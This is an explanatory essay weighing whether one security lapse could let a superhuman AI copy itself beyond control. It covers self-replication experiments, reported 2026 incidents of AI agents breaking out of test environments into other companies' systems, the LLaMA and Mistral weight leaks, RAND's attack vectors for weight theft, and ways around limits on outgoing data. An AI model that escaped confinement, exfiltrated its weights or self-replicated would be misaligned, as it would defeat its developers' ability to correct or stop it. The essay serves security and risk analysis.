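# Could one security lapse at an AI lab let a superhuman system spread out of control?

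## The claim and the conditions it depends on

In AI safety research, loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. One possible cause is a failure of computer security. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and guard their most capable systems, known as frontier models, in large data centres. Some researchers argue that a single security lapse, such as a technical flaw or a dishonest employee, could let an advanced system reach computers outside the company, copy itself from machine to machine and end up in too many places for anyone to remove it.

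In the strongest form of the claim, one security lapse at one developer is enough to let a superhuman system get a working copy of itself onto a machine the developer does not control. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at the relevant tasks, especially hacking, planning and research. The copies would then multiply faster than people could find and delete them, and after some point no company or government could reverse the process. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, explain that some researchers would put effort into preventing such disasters even if they are unlikely, because nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards.

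Versions of the idea are several years old. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI on one computer could replicate itself on any others it had access to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI threatens human survival. In August 2026, in a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *When AI goes rogue*, Soares described a worst case in which AI agents seize computing power and enlist trusting humans to help them escape or replicate. He said, "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on."

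In May 2026 Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research in Berkeley, told The Guardian that people would soon be unable to stop a rogue AI, because it could send out its own weights and set up copies on thousands of machines (reported in Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). The remark accompanied a paper he co-wrote, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), in which models broke into deliberately vulnerable test servers and installed working copies there. The paper warns that once an agent starts replicating outside the infrastructure it began on, "there is no single off switch".

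Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive came close to the same position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, equally at odds with its developer's intentions, could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. His version is milder than Ladish's. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and does not say that removal would be impossible.

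Governments have recognised part of the worry. A joint statement from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit lists autonomous replication without human permission among the ways a model might evade oversight and pose severe risks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces that statement and also quotes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR argues that the harm a misbehaving agent can do is limited as long as people can easily catch it and shut it down, and that replication raises the limit.

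Many security professionals are unpersuaded. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can assert any science-fiction plot if they don't have to show how it could happen. It is fair to ask for that explanation, which has to spell out the steps.

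### Weights, sandboxes and ways out

A model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it means loading the weights into the memory of specialised processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs), which calculate the model's output piece by piece. An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out the commands it writes.

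Model weights are large files. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights. According to Air and colleagues, they take up about 119 gigabytes, and running the model requires two high-end data-centre GPUs, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The most capable models may need substantially more hardware.

Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine a program. Often the model's commands run on one server while its weights sit on others elsewhere in the company's network. An agent can therefore break out of its sandbox and act on the internet while all the model's calculations still happen on the developer's own machines. The developer can then shut it down, if it notices the escape. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *But have the weights left the server* argued that exfiltration, moving the weights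 out of the protected network, is much harder for a model than leaving a sandbox, partly because developers can limit how much data flows out.

News coverage often blurs three kinds of lapse:

- In a leak, someone with authorised access makes the weights public.
- In a theft, an outsider or a disloyal insider takes them.
- In an escape, the model itself acts outside the computers meant to confine it, whether or not its weights leave the lab.

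After a leak or theft, the developer has permanently lost control of the model's weights, but people still decide where the model runs and what it works on. In an escape, no person makes those decisions, but the weights may stay where they were. The strong claim requires both that the weights are on outside machines and that nobody is in charge of them. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) classified the recorded incidents in October 2026 and found that AI systems had already broken out of their own confinement and into other people's computers. Full escape was still hypothetical, though Sourbut thought it might be near.

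### Three things people call spread

The claim is about self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, application code and runtime environment. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), two physicists of AI, use a stricter test in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They count a new member of an AI population only when it is active and able to help add further members. This excludes weights stored on a hijacked disk and hijacked machines with nothing running on them. They count a lead agent and its helpers as one member.

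People also share model weights, and writers often describe this in the same words they use for a model copying itself. The Effective Altruism Forum post *You can't just unplug superintelligence* compares an advanced AI to a virus that copies itself between devices, and supports the comparison with open models that appear on file-sharing networks soon after release. Those copies exist because people wanted them. Each one sits idle until its owner runs it and chooses its task. Nobody can recall these files, which is a serious problem in itself, but download counts measure human demand and don't show whether the model could have got onto even one machine without help.

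A capability can also spread without anyone transferring a file, when another developer trains a model that can do the same things. The delay before that happens is called the capability lag. Rivals can shorten it by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Most of the historical evidence on how fast AI spreads concerns downloads and rivals catching up, and it bears only indirectly on the strong claim. The more people hold a capable model, the more of them could deliberately set a copy loose. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release by humans as a separate threat from an AI acting on its own initiative. They note that the AI would face extra barriers, since a rogue frontier system would first have to get its weights out or recreate them.

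### The chain of conditions

For one lapse to end in a system that nobody can stop, all of the following have to hold.

1. A lapse occurs at a developer that has such a system.
2. The system or its weights get out.
3. The system finds hardware that can run it.
4. Each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy.
5. Removal stays slower than growth, even after people notice and respond.
6. The system is superhuman and acts against its developer's wishes.

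An AI differs most from an ordinary computer virus in its hardware needs, since a virus will run on almost anything. According to Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, a replicating model would have to secure computing power, storage, memory and the money to pay for them. It could earn the money honestly, get it through crime, or avoid paying by breaking into other people's machines. Crawley and Tanaka add possibilities that weaken the second condition. An escaped agent that cannot take its own weights might run an open-weight model on hijacked hardware, or use stolen credentials to run more agents on a company's service. The number of agents would still grow, although the new ones might be less capable than the original, and a company can cut off stolen credentials.

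The only direct assessment of removal comes from METR. It judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not have made a sizeable rogue deployment that would withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down, as Futurism reported in May, though it warned that the risk could increase rapidly. The assessment covers systems a company is actively trying to stop. Copies on strangers' computers in a dozen countries would pose a different problem, because no single organisation has the authority to switch them all off.

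The last condition requires both ability and inclination. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. An experiment that instructs a model to copy itself measures only capability. Without superhuman ability, the system would be closer to a very bad computer worm, which defenders may find expensive to deal with but can study and outthink.

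People who differ modestly on each condition can end up far apart on the whole claim. Someone who gives every condition an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 26% for the whole chain. At 50% each, the result is under 2%. But the conditions are not independent. A system good enough at hacking to get its weights out of a well-defended lab is probably also good at finding hardware and hiding, so success at the second condition should raise one's estimate for the next three. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on the superhuman condition, and evidence from weaker models is less conclusive than either side would like.

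### Doubling time and the reproduction number

The fourth and fifth conditions are about arithmetic. If a population of copies grows at a steady rate, its size after time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start and d is the doubling time. One copy that doubles daily becomes 1,024 after ten days and just over a million after twenty. With a doubling time of a week, the million takes twenty weeks. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that puts the median time for an organisation to detect an intrusion at ten days. In ten days, a population that doubles weekly has not quite reached three copies. Much of the disagreement about whether people could respond in time is really a disagreement about d.

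The formula takes growth for granted, however. Whether there is any growth depends on the reproduction number, R, a quantity epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. Here it is the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before it is gone. Suppose 100 copies are running, and count the copies in each later generation:

| Generation | R = 0.9 | R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
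| 1 | 90 | 110 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |
| 20 | 12 | 673 |
| 50 | fewer than 1 | 11,739 |
| 100 | effectively 0 | about 1.4 million |

If each copy makes an average of 0.9 new copies, an outbreak that starts with 100 copies produces about 1,000 in total, including the originals, and then dies out without further intervention. If the average is 1.1, the population doubles roughly every seven generations until suitable machines run out. That takes about a week if a generation lasts a day, but if a generation lasts a month, defenders have about seven months between doublings.

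Crawley and Tanaka show what R consists of. In their simplest model each copy repeatedly tries to add others. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of copies a success adds, and μ the share of existing copies lost in the time τ that one attempt takes. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = N(κq − μ)/τ

The population grows if κq exceeds μ, or equivalently if R = κq/μ exceeds 1. As an invented example, if each attempt takes a day and succeeds one time in five, each success adds one copy, and a tenth of the copies disappear daily, then R is 2 and the population doubles about once a week. If defenders remove a quarter of the copies each day instead, R falls to 0.8 and the population shrinks, even though the model is as good at hacking as before. The equation assumes that machines never become scarce, so it describes the early phase of an outbreak and does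 not predict its final size.

Because R is an average, chance also matters when an escape starts with a single copy. If every copy has a constant chance of disappearing and a constant chance of making one new copy, then by standard probability theory the line from one founder has a 1/R chance of dying out. When R is 1.1, that chance is 91%, so most single escapes would fail. With a hundred founders and the same R, at least one line would almost certainly survive.

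Cooperation makes the starting number matter even more. In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, copies work together on each attempt, so the chance of success rises with the size of the group, and R rises with it. In their hypothetical example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to replace its losses, so its R is 0.5 and it shrinks. The same agents in a group larger than about 463 would grow without limit. A developer that tested only the small group would see it shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any scale. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that existing agents are near such a threshold. OpenAI has published measurements of how teams of agents perform on cybersecurity-related tasks only for teams of up to 16, but it has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem.

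## The LLaMA leak of 2023

A leading AI developer has already lost control of a model's weights through a single lapse. In March 2023 someone put LLaMA, then Meta's newest language model, on the internet for anyone to download, and Meta never managed to withdraw it. The case is good evidence about how weights get out and how hard they are to remove afterwards, but much weaker evidence about an AI that spreads by itself, because people did all the copying.

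### How the files got out

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. The research paper reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept the weights of their newest models private and let the public use them only through websites and paid connections. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta instead promised to share the weights, case by case, with researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

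Meta had reasons to be careful with LLaMA. Three months earlier it had shut down Galactica, a chatbot for scientists, after three days of criticism, partly because it cited research papers that did not exist. Meta's lawyers and policy staff also objected to an open release of LLaMA. According to The New York Times (2023), they warned that powerful technology could reach people with bad intentions and that Meta would take the blame. Meta still released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company. Once a researcher had downloaded the files, little besides the licence prevented them from passing the files on.

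On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. With a torrent, people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so no central server holds it. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, had compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public.

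One approved recipient probably leaked the model. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, looked through the partly downloaded torrent and found a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. Presser inferred that the leaker was an outside researcher, not a Meta employee, and thought Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records.

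With thousands of recipients, a leak was likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 4,000 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98%. With 50 recipients, it would be about 5%. Vetting lowers the risk from each person, but the number of people matters just as much.

### Why Meta could not take it back

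Presser's link led straight to Meta's servers and was much faster than the torrent, so he shared it on Twitter with a short script that downloaded everything. Meta disabled the link within two hours, at about two in the morning, while Presser was at a party. He told The Verge three days after the leak that he went down to the basement and within 90 minutes had copied all four models, totaling 219 gigabytes, to a commercial storage service that charged nothing for downloads. His next announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the files.

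Meta responded with copyright takedown requests, which it was already filing in the first days, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta sent a notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about the page that held Presser's script for downloading LLaMA. GitHub removed that page and the copies other users had made, 403 repositories in all. The weights were stored elsewhere, so the removals made them a little harder to find but did not affect the torrent or the copies people already had.

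A takedown notice works when a company hosts the material and wants to obey the law. In a torrent, every downloader can also be a host, and many are anonymous or live in other countries. Presser correctly predicted in early March that "the torrent isn't going anywhere".

A more basic reason published weights are hard to recall is that they are ordinary files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A copy needs no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off, repair it or add a safeguard later. Deleting 99 of every 100 copies would have achieved very little, since anyone with a surviving copy could make more.

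Meta failed to contain the leak even though the model itself put up no resistance, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to clean up after a lapse. But a stored file is unusually easy to hide, because it uses no processing power and sends no data. An AI that was copying itself would have to occupy expensive hardware and send large amounts of data across networks, which would give defenders more to look for.

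### From data centre to phone in ten days

At first, hardware looked like a serious limit. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own machines that could run the largest version. Even the 13-billion-parameter version needed a data-centre GPU that cost a few dollars an hour to rent.

LLaMA became easier to run within days. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a program for running it on an Apple laptop. The program used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduced the 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to 4. Willison had it running on a laptop that night and had thought this was still years away.

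By 12 March another programmer had the small version working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token (a word or part of a word). A day later someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. At that speed a hundred-word answer takes roughly an hour, so this was more a demonstration than a useful product. The largest version also became cheaper to run. Presser passed on a comment from a user who reported fitting it onto a single GPU rented for $1.50 an hour, when people had expected to need eight.

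Adapting the model was cheap too. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions. The team trained it on 52,000 example instructions and answers and estimated that reproducing it would cost under $600 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). In a preliminary evaluation, it behaved much like text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. A week earlier, Presser had guessed that it might take a year or so before people had their own ChatGPT at home.

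The team took its public demonstration of Alpaca offline on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The source code stayed public, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Meta had intended LLaMA for university researchers, so Alpaca could have existed without the leak, but the leak let anyone with a few hundred dollars try the same method.

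The speed with which human programmers reduced LLaMA's hardware needs in 2023 matters more to the question of uncontrolled spread than the particular devices it ran on. An estimate of how many machines could host an escaped model may quickly go out of date if it assumes that the model's hardware needs stay fixed. A superhuman system might reduce its own needs, although nothing about LLaMA shows that it could.

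### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. They gave the example of a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws, but argued that a company can update a central service when people abuse it, whereas a public model "will always be available to bad actors".

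The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model remotely or inside a sandbox that Meta ran. Either arrangement would have allowed a good deal of research without handing out the weights, but would have limited what researchers could examine and change. VentureBeat reported that some experts considered the letter a threat to open-source AI, just as Congress was making AI regulation a priority.

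Meta then became more open, releasing Llama 2 on 18 July with its weights, free for research and most commercial use. *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023) mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. The leak had helped to reveal that demand. In *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that would-be users of the leaked model urged the company to open it up, and that executives then debated the question in weekly calls. The article also quotes Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, who said of the attempt to keep the first model private that "it felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

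LeCun had favoured open releases long before the leak, so Meta might have released Llama 2 even without it. Once Llama 2 was out, anyone could legally download a newer model, and the leaked files mattered far less. The leak directly gave the public about four and a half months of early access, but any influence it had on Meta's later policy may have mattered more.

### Feared harms and documented ones

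Jeffrey Ladish, who now expects that people will soon be unable to stop a rogue AI, gave one of the loudest warnings in March 2023. He told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted such forecasts, noting that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time and that there seemed to be no documented cases. Three months after the leak, the senators' list of known misuse was short. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Alpaca had given false and troubling answers.

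More serious cases followed. *Malla* (2024) examined criminal services built on language models and found two that ran on Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model that other developers had made from LLaMA. Other criminal services had misused two of OpenAI's closed models, which were better than Pygmalion-13B at writing malicious code and phishing messages, so criminals had little need of leaked weights at that point. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military AI applications on an early version of Llama. By then Meta had been giving Llama models away for more than a year.

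These cases are a minimum. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer, and a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, so nobody knows how much of the spam since 2023 came from LLaMA. Still, no publicly known disaster or major cyberattack has been traced to the leaked weights.

Researchers also benefited from the LLaMA models. *Position* (2025), which argues that frontier labs should be required to release small models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives to build tools for testing, defending or interpreting AI systems. That count includes work on models Meta released on purpose, so only some of the benefit came from the leak.

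Containment failed completely, and the damage stayed small because the model could not do much. LLaMA could continue a piece of text, often fluently but often wrongly. Presser was unimpressed that the 33-billion-parameter version seemed unable to identify Captain Picard of *Star Trek*. The model had no detectable goals and could not break into a computer. If Meta had lost a superhuman system in the same way, the torrent would have been just as permanent, and the first person to run the system carelessly could have supplied the remaining conditions for it to spread out of control.

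### The Mistral leak, and the years since

A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-1-70B on Hugging Face and 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. It was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2, and the leaked copy was quantized and carried a hidden watermark meant to identify it. In most early user tests it matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model, and in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder.

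Unlike Meta, Mistral did not mount a legal campaign. Mensch commented on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader "Might consider attribution". One user replied asking him to release the full version, "now that the cat is out of the bag". A watermark may help a company discover who leaked a file, but it can't stop anyone from running the file.

In both cases the weights got out through someone the developer had willingly given them to. Neither leaker had to defeat a company's defences, so the two cases provide little evidence of how well those defences work.

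No leak of a frontier model's weights is publicly known from 2025 or 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes incidents in which models acted outside their test environments, but nobody published the weights. A public leak on the scale of LLaMA's would be hard to miss because strangers could download the files. However, a thief who wanted a model for private use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

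## Stealing model weights: what an outsider has to get past

Unlike the people who leaked Meta's and Mistral's models, someone who wants the weights of a current frontier model would usually have to break in or find an employee willing to help, then move a very large file out before anyone stops the transfer. The nonprofit research organisation RAND studied this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), interviewing 32 experts, including senior security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists in national security.

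Stealing a model's weights lets a thief skip training, which is the expensive part. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run a stolen copy, thieves need only hardware and a description of the model's structure, which they may be able to work out from the weights. They can also change the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

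### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. Most have been used in a documented attack on some computer system. RAND included a few others because experts knew of secret cases or thought the method was likely to work soon.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the victim has not fixed |
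| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a weakness in the login or encryption software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
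| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier's software |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Money spent defending against one category of attack does little against the others, so a company with flawless software can still unknowingly hire a spy. Attackers also look for neglected weaknesses. The break-in at LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Some attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

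The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely different attackers were to succeed with it. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic security, so the scores aren't estimates of anyone's chance of stealing weights from a frontier lab. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and spies, where fewer people have direct experience.

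RAND thinks its assessments may be too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of publicly known weight thefts is weak evidence that no state has stolen any.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defines a security level for each (SL1 to SL5). The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 should also have everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

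| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers required | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None specified | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | None specified | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 | Tightly controlled access, interfaces that make copying hard |
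| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

A leading state can appear in both of the top two classes. SL4 covers the kind of operation it can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful to which it gives its highest priority. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

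The step from SL2 to SL3 may matter most to the question of a single lapse. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab could meet every SL2 requirement and still lose its weights to one disgruntled employee.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided over the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, but others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

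RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need government help.

### The draft SL5 standard and where labs stand

Work on SL5 has since begun. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft of the first standard for that level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort begun in March 2025 that brings together engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but the people listed do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

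In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues advise assuming an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against it, they propose a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the most sensitive weights would sit in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that run only approved software. Each enclave would occupy a single building. Nobody could bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone, and people would work in pairs in the protected areas.

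Some of this is far from current practice. Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections they want, and that chip makers need years to add them. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

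Under that timetable, if a lab waited until it had a dangerous model before deciding whether it needed SL5, the model could spend half a year behind weaker defences. The lab would also choose for itself which models are dangerous enough to need that level of security.

Labs have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private, so it is difficult to say exactly how secure they are today. In 2024, RAND's experts generally believed that many organisations already had many of the measures for the lower levels. The 2028 or 2029 target suggests that SL5 is still some years away. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies that tied stronger safety measures to more capable models. RAND found that such frameworks had not yet set out concrete security plans, and it offered its levels partly to fill that gap.

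In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, as a distinct type of insider threat, since it might try to send out its own weights. They expect many of the defences against states to help, but this version contains no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model. That is a serious omission for the strong claim, because a superhuman system running as thousands of agents might match the assumed workforce of 1,000 experts and would already be running inside the lab.

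### How likely one lapse is, and whether one is enough

The possibility of a single lapse raises two different questions: how often serious lapses are likely to happen somewhere in the industry, and whether a lapse at one point would be enough to lose the weights.

Take frequency first, with invented numbers. Suppose that each of five labs has a 0.1% chance, in any given week, of a lapse serious enough to expose its weights. In a year there are 5 × 52 = 260 chances for this to happen, so the probability of at least one such lapse is

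1 − 0.999^260 ≈ 23%

A single lab would face a risk of about 5% a year and have a roughly even chance of going 13 years without a serious lapse. At least one of the five labs would probably have a serious lapse within three years. One company can therefore have a good record even if the risk across the industry is high. If all five labs cut their weekly risk to 0.01%, their combined annual risk would fall to about 2.6%.

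Whether one lapse is enough for an outsider to steal the weights depends on what other layers of security protect them. RAND requires independent layers from SL3 upwards so that a second control still works when the first one fails. LLaMA had almost no such layers, so one dishonest recipient was enough to leak the weights.

For a second invented example, suppose that a thief has to get past four layers and that each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.1^4 of attempts, or once in 10,000. Now add a 1% chance of something that defeats every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator's account that controls them all. The chance of total failure becomes

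0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.01%

which is about a hundred times higher. Going from four layers to eight would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Cutting the chance of that shared cause from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total risk about ninefold.

Repeated attempts make the difference more obvious. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 1%. It rises to about 64% if each attempt has a 1.01% chance.

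Thiergart and colleagues try to guard against shared causes of failure. Where a protected network has to link two buildings, for example, they require two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Other shared causes are harder to remove. They warn that an attacker who altered an AI chip during manufacture could get around every other security mechanism. A lab that bought all its chips from one supplier would therefore depend on the security of that supplier's factory, even if the lab had eight well-designed layers of its own.

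So the strong claim, that one lapse can be enough, is true only of certain lapses. At a lab with several working layers of security, an ordinary mistake, such as an employee opening a malicious attachment, should not expose the weights, but a mistake in something that all the layers depend on might.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who gets past every other defence still has to get the weights out. Both RAND and the draft SL5 standard rely on weights being much larger than almost anything else a lab needs to send. A lab can install hardware that physically cannot pass more than a fixed amount of data per second. The limit holds even if the thief controls all the software and nobody has noticed the theft.

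One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, transferring it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about nine days.

| Data to move | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 250 gigabytes (the same model, quantized to a quarter of the size) | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
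| 119 gigabytes (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 16 minutes | 26 hours | 11 days |

These times assume the thief uses the whole connection. In practice, the lab's own traffic would take up part of it, and a thief who wanted to stay hidden would send the data more slowly.

Whether nine days is long enough depends on how quickly the lab notices the intrusion. Mandiant's median detection time of ten days would be slightly too slow, although a frontier lab that monitors its outgoing traffic should do better than a typical organisation. The size of the model matters as much as the limit. Quantization, which helped people run LLaMA on laptops, would also let a thief steal a somewhat less accurate copy in a quarter of the time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output the lab legitimately needs to send, and that otherwise the lab needs other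 controls.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

Whether a limit of ten megabits per second is workable depends on what the lab uses the model for. That is enough for about 1.25 million characters of plain text each second, far more than a research team could read, but 10,000 customers each receiving 200 characters a second would exceed it. The proposed SL5 network avoids the problem by having no public-facing systems. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that gets most of a model's value from using it for its own research. A company that sold access to its best model would have to keep a copy somewhere else, under weaker protection, and a thief would presumably go after that copy.

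There are also ways around the limit:

- A person can carry data out of the building. The draft standard itself relies on encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves, so the lab has to guard those drives as carefully as the network.
- A limit protects only the copies behind it. A forgotten backup on an ordinary server has no such protection.
- A rival can use distillation, which needs only the model's answers and no theft of weights.
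- An agent can escape without taking its weights. It takes very little data to send commands to another computer, so a limit that would delay a theft for months might not even slow down an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026.

Limits on outgoing data are therefore a good defence against one step in the chain, the removal of a large model over a network.

### Ideas are easier to steal than weights

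A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how the lab made them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year, so a stolen idea could save a rival a lot of time.

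Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. Ideas also contain much less data. With transfers limited to 1 megabit per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take three months, but a researcher could still explain a valuable training method over lunch, or someone could read it off a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors for ideas, and the people they consulted rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also give information away by accident in a conference talk or casual conversation.

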